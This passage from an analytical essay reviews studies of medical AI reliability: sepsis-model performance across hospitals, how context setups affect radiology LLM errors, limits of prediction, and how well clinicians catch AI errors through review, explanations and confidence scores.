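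Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. According to Epic, by August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version did better at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

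Performance still varied a good deal, although all four systems had tuned the new version beforehand:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model finds 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that begin in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
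| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

At these thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan or Oregon, but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than it expected, or send its nurses far too many false alarms.

Wong and colleagues offer several explanations. The model seems better at predicting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in the hospital. The Michigan and Oregon data came only from large specialist centers, which tend to treat more complicated cases. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and some hospitals get those results faster than others.

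These explanations are all plausible, but four health systems are too few to separate them. The two specialist centers also had the fewest cases starting in the emergency department, so the data can't show whether specialization or where cases began mattered. Part of the spread may come from the patient mix rather than from how the model handles similar patients. Half of MetroHealth's visits lasted less than about five hours, and it is easier to rank a patient with sepsis above someone who soon goes home than to rank two seriously ill inpatients.

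Another complication is that the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it missed cases that doctors never treated. An alert could also prompt those orders, which would help it count as correct. The rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

When a model performs worse at some sites than at others, the problem is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the cases the model was built or tested on and those it is used on. The term doesn't specify which difference matters. Results from more hospitals could show this, because researchers could then compare specialist centers that have many emergency cases with those that have few. Meanwhile, a hospital can follow Wong and colleagues' recommendation to measure the model's performance on its own patients, which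 doesn't require knowing the cause.

### Between ways of setting up the same model

A hospital that buys a language model also decides what information to give it with each question. Wind and colleagues tested how much this matters using 34 models, six setups and 200 multiple-choice radiology questions without images. A radiologist had marked beforehand which wrong options could lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. The researchers counted choosing one of these as a high-risk error, and called the error dangerously overconfident if the model gave much the same answer when asked repeatedly.

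| What the model receives | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A radiologist's explanation of the facts behind the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation and one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Text from a single search of a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search of the same website | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
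| As much retrieved text as the model can take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Accuracy and safety both improved in all 34 models when they received the radiologist's explanation. When the multi-step search replaced the single search, accuracy rose by about two points, but high-risk errors also rose slightly and dangerously overconfident errors rose from 5.7% to 8.0%. Filling the models' context with retrieved text barely changed accuracy compared with the question alone, but it reduced both kinds of error.

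The rise in high-risk errors between the two kinds of search is only 0.7 points, or between one and two questions per model, so it may well be due to chance. The rise in overconfident errors is more convincing, but every model received the same search report for a given question, so a few misleading reports could have led many models to make the same confident mistake. The harm labels are also uncertain, because a second radiologist, who didn't know the first one's labels, agreed on whether an option was high-risk only 59.8% of the time.

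The paper concludes that safety depends more on the setup than on the model. The setup accounted for 43% of the variance in accuracy and 45% of the variance in high-risk errors, compared with 9% and 8% for the model's family, such as Llama or Qwen. This comparison favors the setup for two reasons. First, two of the six setups include an explanation by someone who knew the right answer, which no hospital could provide for a new patient. Across the other four, average accuracy varies only from 73.5% to 78.1%. Second, the figures for family leave out differences between large and small models of the same family, which are counted in the roughly 40% of variance left unexplained. A hospital shouldn't conclude from this study that its choice of model hardly matters.

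Model size mattered less when the evidence was good. The typical standard deviation of high-risk error rates within a model family was 3.8 points with the question alone and 1.0 point with the radiologist's explanation. Extra computation helped little. Generating 20 answers to each question produced small gains, and the longest prompts raised accuracy by half a point while increasing the time per question from 18 to 27 seconds.

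The errors were also concentrated in a few questions. When given only the question, without evidence, more than half of the models made a high-risk error on 15 of the 200 questions, and all 34 models got two of them wrong. Asking again or switching to another model would rarely help with such a question. Since good evidence removed most of the high-risk errors, the models seem to have failed mainly because they lacked information that was available elsewhere.

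### Will more data explain the rest?

Rosenthal and Sabuncu (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine*, argue that some prediction error will always remain because instruments are imprecise, experts disagree when they label cases, models simplify the body, and some biological events, such as mutations, are random. These errors grow the further ahead a model predicts. Rosenthal and Sabuncu compare medicine with weather forecasting, where even the best models can't reliably predict severe weather more than about two weeks ahead. Extending forecasts by three to five days would take sensors with ten times the resolution.

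The other view is that most failures that now look random have causes people could find. In one preliminary test, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's data, and the model performed just as well on the standard test. The developers could apparently have avoided one source of unpredictable behavior without losing accuracy. The effects of the chest drain and the missing blood counts also looked unexplained until somebody investigated.

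The two sides disagree less than they seem to, partly because "more data" can mean more patients or more information about each patient. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 20 of them will develop sepsis. The best possible model gives each one a 20% risk. If it has to make a yes-or-no prediction, it predicts no sepsis for everyone and is wrong about 20. Ten million more records of the same kind wouldn't improve on that. Now suppose a new blood test picks out 20 patients with an 80% risk and leaves 80 with a 5% risk. The model would then predict sepsis only for the first group, and would be wrong about four patients in each group, or eight in all.

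An error that is irreducible with one set of measurements may be avoidable with another. Rosenthal and Sabuncu similarly argue that new kinds of measurement can move the limit of prediction, whereas larger models and datasets can only reach it. Their list of causes muddles this a little because it includes a shortage of data and limited computing power, which more investment could reduce. They also concede that medicine lacks the tools to measure its limits. Without those tools, nobody can tell whether a sepsis model with an AUC of 0.82 is close to the best possible or far below it.

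Small hospitals also have too few cases for precise local testing. Michigan had 1,345 sepsis cases in four months, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within about three points. A hospital with 50 cases a year could only place that sensitivity between about 46% and 74%, and dividing the cases by age or ward would leave too few in each group for a useful estimate. Some variation at such a hospital will stay unexplained even if its cause is simple.

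More data and local testing will probably explain most of the differences in performance between cameras, hospitals and setups, because researchers can vary these and compare the results. They will probably explain less about why one patient develops sepsis and another with the same record doesn't. A better test could usually reveal the correct diagnosis of a patient's current condition, but the correct answer to a forecast may not exist yet.

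This is also a reason to distrust very high scores on forecasts. Rosenthal and Sabuncu advise more skepticism as reported performance rises, because the researchers may have simplified the task or included information that wouldn't be available in practice. In the example with the new blood test, no model without such information could be right about more than 92 of the 100 patients on average, so a reported accuracy of 98% should prompt a search for the leak. The first Epic model, for example, used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, but these orders are a good sign of sepsis mainly because a doctor already suspects an infection.

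## Can clinicians catch the errors when they review outputs?

When nobody can predict which outputs will be wrong, the only safeguard at the bedside is a clinician who reviews them. But reviewers sometimes overturn correct outputs, much as the members of the public in the study by Bean and colleagues lost some of the models' correct suggestions. If reviewers overturn a share f of the correct outputs, and e and c are again the model's error rate and the share of errors caught, the final error rate is

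e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If e = 5%, c = 15.8% and f = 2%, then 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong. The value of c comes from an experiment with junior clinicians, described below, and the other two are invented for illustration. The reviewers correct 8 of the 50 errors and leave 42, but they also overturn 19 of the 950 correct outputs. That makes 61 errors, so review has raised the error rate from 5% to about 6.1%.

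Review lowers the error rate only if c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e, where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers overturn, and f is the share of correct outputs they overturn. For a model with a 5% error rate, reviewers have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. If they overturn 2% of correct outputs, they need to catch more than 38% of the errors. For a model with a 1% error rate, the ratio has to exceed 99, so a more accurate model is harder for reviewers to improve on.

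The formula weights all errors equally, so a reviewer who catches dangerous errors and introduces only trivial ones could prevent harm while raising the error rate. A hospital that relies on review still needs rough estimates of both c and f, but most studies measure only c.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound model

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a model starts to fail. They recruited 11 experienced doctors, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students in Germany, and refer to all 48 as physicians, including the students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, with a visual display of the sound, and classified them as normal or abnormal.

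An AI system gave its own classification of every recording. The researchers told participants that it had been 96% accurate in validation, then edited its outputs by hand so that its accuracy fell over four stages of ten recordings each. In the last stage, every classification was wrong, and the display came from a different recording than the sound, which gave participants an extra sign that something was broken.

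| Stage | AI's accuracy | AI's errors in ten recordings | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | Above the AI's, below unassisted |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 misses | Above the AI's, below unassisted |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 58.3% |

In the first stage, the participants were wrong on 18.5% of the recordings, while the AI alone would have been wrong on 10%. The share of the AI's correct outputs that they overturned, f, was therefore between at least 9.5%, if they all accepted its one error, and about 21%, if they all caught it. Even the lower figure is far above the 2% in the illustration.

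In the last stage every output was wrong, so the participants' accuracy equals the share of errors they caught. They caught 58.3%, only 8.3 percentage points more than someone would catch by ignoring the AI and tossing a coin.

Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned the decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed it.

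Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and hope that committing to a view first makes people harder to mislead. Judging first didn't help here, as that group got 52.1% right in the last stage, compared with 64.6% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the difference is not statistically significant in a simple comparison, so the safer reading is that judging first made no difference.

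The group that judged first also provides the clearest evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. In the later stages, their final answers were less accurate than their initial unassisted ones, even though they heard the same recording both times and the only new information was a classification that was often wrong. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the results, because their unassisted answers did not get significantly less accurate as the experiment went on.

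Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. The experiment can't confirm this because everyone heard the same figure.

### What share of errors reviewers catch

The 15.8% in the opening illustration comes from a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. According to Ashoo, the researchers gave junior clinicians medical information written by GPT-4o in simulated encounters and counted how many of the fabricated statements the clinicians found. About 13% of the clinicians found none. As a group, the clinicians were no better at finding fabrications when the clinical stakes were higher.

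Results were more mixed in a trial with real patients at a paediatric emergency department. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial, based on an October 2026 preprint. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analyzed 117 cases, of which 58 had AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing them.

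The doctors removed 18 of 22 statements that had no support in the child's record, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A doctor might remove an unsupported statement just because it is unnecessary, so the 18 removals may include some that nobody recognized as errors.

None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. Finding no serious errors in 58 AI-assisted records is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, by the rule of three. Families understood the documents equally well in both groups.

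Wrongly expanded abbreviations also occur outside that hospital. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). In one, the model expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition".

Radiologists can miss errors in their own specialty. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time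 when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose correctly 82.3% of the time when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

With these numbers and wrong suggestions on 30% of the mammograms, the formula gives an error rate of about 29% for the most experienced readers and about 38% for the least experienced. Even review by the most experienced readers would barely lower the error rate. Both rates probably overstate the danger to patients, because the categories are fine-grained and a reader can be off by one without much harm.

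An older example comes from ECG machines that print their own interpretation. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of tracings that the machine had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

| Reviewers | Error | Share caught | Setting | Reported by |
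|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior clinicians | Fabricated statement | 15.8% | Simulated | Ashoo |
| Least experienced radiologists | Wrong mammogram category | 19.8% | Simulated | *Augmentation or erosion?* |
| Most experienced radiologists | Wrong mammogram category | 45.5% | Simulated | *Augmentation or erosion?* |
| Emergency doctors | Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 27% | Real patients | Yesil |
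| Emergency doctors | Unsupported statement | 82% | Real patients | Yesil |
| Doctors and final-year students | Wrong heart-sound class, last stage | 58% | Simulated | Schlicker and colleagues |
| Clinicians | False report of atrial fibrillation | About 75% | ECG readings | *Black Box Warning* |

The share of errors that clinicians catch ranges from about a sixth to more than four-fifths, so a hospital can't apply the rate from one task to another. In the discharge trial, the share varied threefold between two kinds of error in the same set of documents.

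### Does training in AI protect doctors?

In April 2026, *NEJM AI* published a randomized trial of automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT for diagnosis. Its protocol is *Trust or Verify?* (2025), and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes the design. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group's suggestions were free of errors, and the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's.

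Ashoo reports that the group that received flawed suggestions was 76% accurate, compared with 90% for the other group. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the participants who consulted it, the gap among them would be about 20 points instead of 14.

The 14-point gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm from wrong advice, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. If unaided physicians would have scored 82% on the same cases, 8 of those points would be the benefit of correct advice and only 6 the harm from wrong advice. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

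The trial shows that 20 hours of training don't remove automation bias. Ashoo also writes that the training made no difference to it, but the trial can't show that because every participant had the training.

Wrong AI advice can leave clinicians less accurate than they would have been without the model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports another simulated study, in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their baseline. Correct recommendations made an accurate decision much more likely.

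### When outcomes contradict the model

A doctor who can't tell from a single output that the model is wrong might find out from the outcomes of many patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors learn from such outcomes. They used an online survey platform to recruit people who said they were physicians. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

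The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct answer to be the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

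| | Highly sensitive | Low sensitivity | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Second experiment: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians followed the labels when deciding whom to treat, and they still believed the labels after 60 patients. In the first experiment, many patients therefore went without a drug that would have helped them. In the second, the physicians gave a useless drug and thought it worked.

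The evidence against the labels in the first experiment was weaker than it looks, though. An average physician treated about 27 patients with the "highly sensitive" label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, the two groups' recovery rates could easily differ by 28 points in either direction by chance. The ratings differed by 18.5 points, and a physician who started out trusting the labels and saw similar recovery rates could reasonably still believe in a modest difference.

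The ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. The average physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients. If the recovery rates in the two groups look the same, that is enough patients to rule out an effect of more than roughly 23 points, but both average ratings were far above that.

Some physicians may have answered a different question by reading "effective" as "most people who take it get better." The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which matches the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so a physician who read the word this way would give that rating without misjudging the data. But treated patients with the other label recovered just as often, so this reading can't explain why the physicians rated the drug about 20 points lower for them.

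The physicians also treated most of the patients the AI recommended for treatment, so they learned little about how those patients would have done without the drug. Similarly, clinics that scan only the patients an ECG model flags learn little about the patients it misses.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible. The disease and the drug were invented, so the physicians had no prior knowledge of them, and nobody told them whether the AI system had been validated. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. A warning that the system was experimental might have changed the result.

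### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers might miss errors because they trust the model too much, because they lack time, because a wrong output looks just like a correct one, or because they never find out which outputs were wrong. These causes call for different remedies, but most of the experiments don't separate them.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of misplaced trust, which would require showing everyone the same outputs and varying only what they are told about the model's reliability. Schlicker and colleagues come closest to isolating deference, since their participants gave up correct first answers after seeing a wrong one from the AI. But people can defer because they doubt themselves, even if they don't trust the AI very much. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' average trust was only 3.4 in the first stage and 3.0 in the last.

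Clinicians' stated trust in AI may also be a poor guide to their behavior. In their first experiment, Vinas and colleagues asked the physicians how reliable they thought the AI was and what they thought of AI in general. Neither answer was significantly related to how often the physicians gave the drug. If that holds more widely, a hospital can't identify its over-reliant clinicians by asking them how much they trust AI.

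Reviewers can miss errors even when they aren't rushed. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could replay each recording as often as they liked, and they still accepted wrong outputs. Time pressure would probably make reviewers miss more errors, but none of these studies compared rushed reviewers with unrushed ones.

Clinicians are likely to have little time for review, because hospitals often buy these tools to save time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 physicians wrote discharge documents for simulated patients, either from scratch or by reviewing and editing a model's drafts. Reviewing a draft summary took on average 59 seconds less than writing one, but the confidence interval runs from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more. Referral letters took longer with the drafts. If careful review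 takes up most of the time saved, clinicians whose managers insist on the saving will review less carefully.

In the discharge trial, doctors removed 82% of the unsupported statements but corrected 27% of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. This is the best evidence that clinicians are more likely to miss errors with no visible cue. General trust and time pressure can't easily explain the gap, because the reviewers, the model and the working conditions were the same for both kinds of error. More likely, an unsupported statement stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation reads smoothly. The doctors may also have considered the abbreviations too minor to correct.

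The fabrication study supports the same conclusion. Clinicians didn't find more fabrications when the stakes were high, which suggests that lack of effort wasn't why they missed them. This evidence is indirect because the clinicians knew that no real patient was at risk.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the *NEJM AI* trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both, the trial can't separate the effect of a warning on a particular case from the effect of a general correction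 to their expectations.

A cue helps reviewers catch errors only if they recognize it. In the last stage of the heart-sound experiment, participants accepted about 42% of the wrong outputs even though the picture on the screen didn't match the sound.

When feedback is late or absent, reviewers can't tell whether their corrections are right. In the opening illustration, the reviewers change 27 of 1,000 outputs, and 19 of those changes are mistakes. If they count all 27 as the model's errors, they will think the model is 97.3% accurate when it is really 95% accurate. Their experience will increase their trust in the model, even though they have missed most of its errors.

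Vinas and colleagues removed this cause by showing every outcome at once, and the physicians still didn't learn. The online workers in the assembly-line experiment by Bansal and colleagues did learn when to distrust a model, probably because they got a different kind of feedback. They found out after each decision whether the model's advice had been wrong, and its errors occurred on objects that shared visible features. The physicians learned only whether a patient recovered. Because patients can recover without treatment or fail to recover with it, the physicians couldn't tell from a single outcome that a label was wrong. They would have had to tally outcomes across patients, which few people do in their heads.

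Most clinical outcomes are like those in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, so a hospital would probably achieve less by telling doctors each patient's outcome than by counting the outcomes and reporting the error rate.

### When clinicians do catch errors

Some studies are more encouraging. In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's university, reports that wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation lowered the public's accuracy by about 21%, while the physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students were more likely than the physicians to accept wrong advice.

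There is good evidence that experience protects people from AI errors on a task they know. Dratsch and colleagues found this trend among radiologists. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more training was strongly protective in a simulation with 20 radiology residents. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, but they had only 11 experienced doctors, too few for a firm conclusion.

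Studies of trainees therefore probably underestimate how well senior clinicians would do. The fabrication study tested only junior clinicians. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 novice medical students, whose accuracy fell when the AI's explanations were misleading. But junior doctors do much of the routine work in many hospitals, so results from trainees are still relevant to practice.

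The dermatology experiment's result on judging first also differs from that of Schlicker and colleagues. Both physicians and members of the public deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, according to Columbia DBMI. The two results may be compatible, because the AI is often right and more deference doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Judging first may also help only people who have good reason to be confident in their first answer, and the heart-sound participants rated their own skill at listening to hearts as average. A hospital could try it and risk little except time, but shouldn't count on it to catch errors.

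*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers tried to tell notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, and did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that the physicians weren't copying. The result suggests that the chatbot didn't change the notes much overall. But if most of its content matched what the physicians would have written anyway, they could have copied it without making their notes noticeably different. The comparison also didn't test what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

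Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, cite simulation studies in which clinicians reliably caught unsafe recommendations. In their pilot, an emergency physician reviewed 30 outputs that had passed an automatic safety check and rated five as potentially harmful because of mistakes such as a misread lab result. So a clinician whose only job is to look for harm can find errors that software has missed. The pilot had only one reviewer and no answer key, so it can't show how many errors the physician missed.

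### How far planted errors resemble real ones

Researchers plant errors so that they know which outputs are wrong and have enough of them to analyze. This makes errors much more common than they would be with a working model. After the first ten mammograms, the radiologists saw wrong suggestions on 30% of the rest, and half of the recommendations in the traffic-light trial were wrong. In the African primary care study, only 3.4% of the responses contained fabricated or inaccurate content.

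People who rarely encounter errors tend to stop looking for them. Schlicker and colleagues point out that staying vigilant is especially hard when a system has so far worked flawlessly. A clinician who reviews 20 outputs a day from a model that errs on 1% of them will encounter about one error a week. Experiments that last an hour and contain many errors could therefore overestimate the share of errors that clinicians would catch in practice. People who know they are in a study may also be more careful than usual.

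Other features of the experiments make reviewers look worse than they are. The heart-sound participants had no patient to examine, no history beyond age and sex, and no colleague to ask. In practice, a doctor who hears an odd murmur can order a scan. The researchers also choose how subtle the planted errors are, so a low catch rate may partly reflect their choice. Some biases therefore overstate reviewers' ability and others understate it, and the evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. The discharge trial avoids most of these biases because the errors were the model's own and the patients were real, but it took place in one department and counted only 44 errors of the two kinds, none of them omissions.

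In nearly all of these studies, the reviewer also had some way to judge the output, such as the sound of the heart, the mammogram or the child's record. Automation bias increases as an output gets harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. For a task like estimating a weak heart from an ECG that looks normal, a reviewer has nothing to go on. If reviewers overturn outputs on such a task, they will overturn correct and wrong ones at the same rate, so c equals f. For a yes-or-no output, the formula then becomes

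e + f(1 − 2e)

If reviewers cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, overturning some of them causes more errors than accepting them all, provided the model is right more than half the time. For example, if a model gives yes-or-no answers with a 5% error rate, reviewers who overturn 2% of them at random raise the error rate to 6.8%.

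## Can explanations, confidence scores or a second AI show when to doubt?

Reviewers who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones could still improve on a model if they had another way to know which outputs to doubt. Developers have proposed four warning signals: an explanation of the output, a confidence score, a refusal to answer when confidence is low, and a check by a second system.

A signal makes errors foreseeable only if the outputs it marks are wrong more often than the rest. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong and a signal marks 100 outputs. If the marked outputs include 40 of the errors, 40% of them are wrong, compared with about 1% of the rest. If they include only 5, the signal does no better than picking 100 outputs at random.

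Even a good signal doesn't give the clinician the right answer. Suppose it marks 100 yes-or-no outputs as doubtful, and 40 of them are wrong. A clinician who reversed all 100 would correct 40 errors and create 60. The clinician needs a better way to handle doubtful outputs, such as ordering another test.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, similarly says that explanations should help people anticipate what a model will do and recognize how it might fail.

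*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes interpretable models from explainable ones. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short decision tree or a score that adds up points for risk factors. An explainable system keeps an opaque model, such as a neural network, and adds a second algorithm that gives a simpler account of the first model's outputs. This account, called a post hoc explanation, may be a list of the inputs that mattered most or a heat map that colors the parts of an image that most influenced the output.

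A readable model can reveal some errors in advance. The first Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. If a readable score gave points for these orders, a doctor who had just prescribed antibiotics would see that a high score mostly reflected that prescription. But reading the formula doesn't show whether its weights are right, so nobody could confirm a 12% risk of stroke by adding up the points again.

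Simpler models can also be less accurate. The older ECG score, built from six visible findings, detected about half the share of people with weak hearts that the Mayo Clinic's neural network did. The two were tested on different patients, so the comparison is rough, but a clinic that used only the readable score would probably miss many more cases. Babic and colleagues would accept lower accuracy where fairness requires a rule that everyone can inspect, such as in deciding who gets a scarce dialysis machine. For most diagnoses, they would choose the more accurate model.

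Babic and colleagues mainly criticize post hoc explanations, which come from a second algorithm. Developers fit this algorithm to the opaque model's outputs, not to data on which patients were ill, so it can explain a wrong output as plausibly as a right one. It also only approximates the model, because a perfect copy would be as complicated as the original. Users may gain what they call "ersatz understanding", a feeling that they understand the model when the stated reasons may have had little to do with its output. Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation, and *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

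Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticized these methods in the same year, in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) summarizes one of their objections, that an explanation is not a justification. A heat map might accurately show that a model relied on the lower left lung, but the doctor still wouldn't know whether the model was right to identify pneumonia there.

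Heat maps may highlight the wrong part of an image. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 test of seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays, covering ten conditions. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that the heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease. A badly placed heat map could mean that the map misrepresents the model or that the model relied on the wrong part of the image. Only the second is a reason to doubt the diagnosis, and the doctor can't tell which has happened.

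### Do explanations help clinicians?

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Human experts also give inaccurate accounts of how they reached a judgment, and doctors rely on them anyway.

The best evidence for explanations is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who saw heat maps along with the AI's output were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the output alone. They were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong (c in the earlier formula rose) and to follow it when it was right (f fell).

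Post hoc explanations can help with tasks that clinicians can already check. For example, a radiologist can look at the area highlighted by a heat map and judge whether it contains a lesion. But on an ECG that looks normal, a heat map would highlight a stretch of tracing in which the cardiologist sees nothing unusual, which gives no grounds for accepting or rejecting the AI's output.

Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that other experiments were less favorable. In some, explanations increased automation bias or made people and AI perform worse together than without them. One study found that explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models. In another, people trusted explanations with no real content about as much as genuine ones. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making users commit to their own judgment first, but that made no clear difference in the heart-sound experiment.

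*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of an explanation matters. In the study, 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 simulated cases of lung disease with a conversational AI that explained its suggestions as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The researchers also varied how often the AI was wrong.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Trust (1 to 5) | Seconds per case |
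|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 4.05 | 93 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 3.53 | 106 |
| Table | 96.8% | 3.02 | 88 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 4.17 | 92 |

Trust differed by more than a point between formats, while accuracy hardly changed. A vendor could evidently make doctors trust a system more by changing the format, without improving their diagnoses. But the doctors were right about nearly every case, so a format could hardly improve their accuracy. Every condition also included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation was better than none.

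### Confidence that is right on average

A calibrated confidence score is closer to a direct warning, because a clinician can be more suspicious of a diagnosis given with 60% confidence than of one given with 99%.

Calibration is an average over everyone who gets the same score, though. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 moles a 10% chance of being cancerous, and 100 of them are, so the model is perfectly calibrated at that score. If 800 of the moles were photographed with a new camera and 200 with an old one, the true rates could be 5% (40 cancers) and 30% (60 cancers). A clinic that removes moles with a predicted risk above 20% would remove none of them, leaving 60 cancers among the 200 photographed with the old camera.

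If the clinic knows about the cameras, it can calibrate the model separately for each, but nobody will know to make a correction if the 200 moles belong to a hidden subgroup.

Developers sometimes measure a language model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree. That wouldn't have worked well in the radiology study by Wind and colleagues, where the models were almost as consistent on potentially harmful wrong answers as on their answers overall.

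### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

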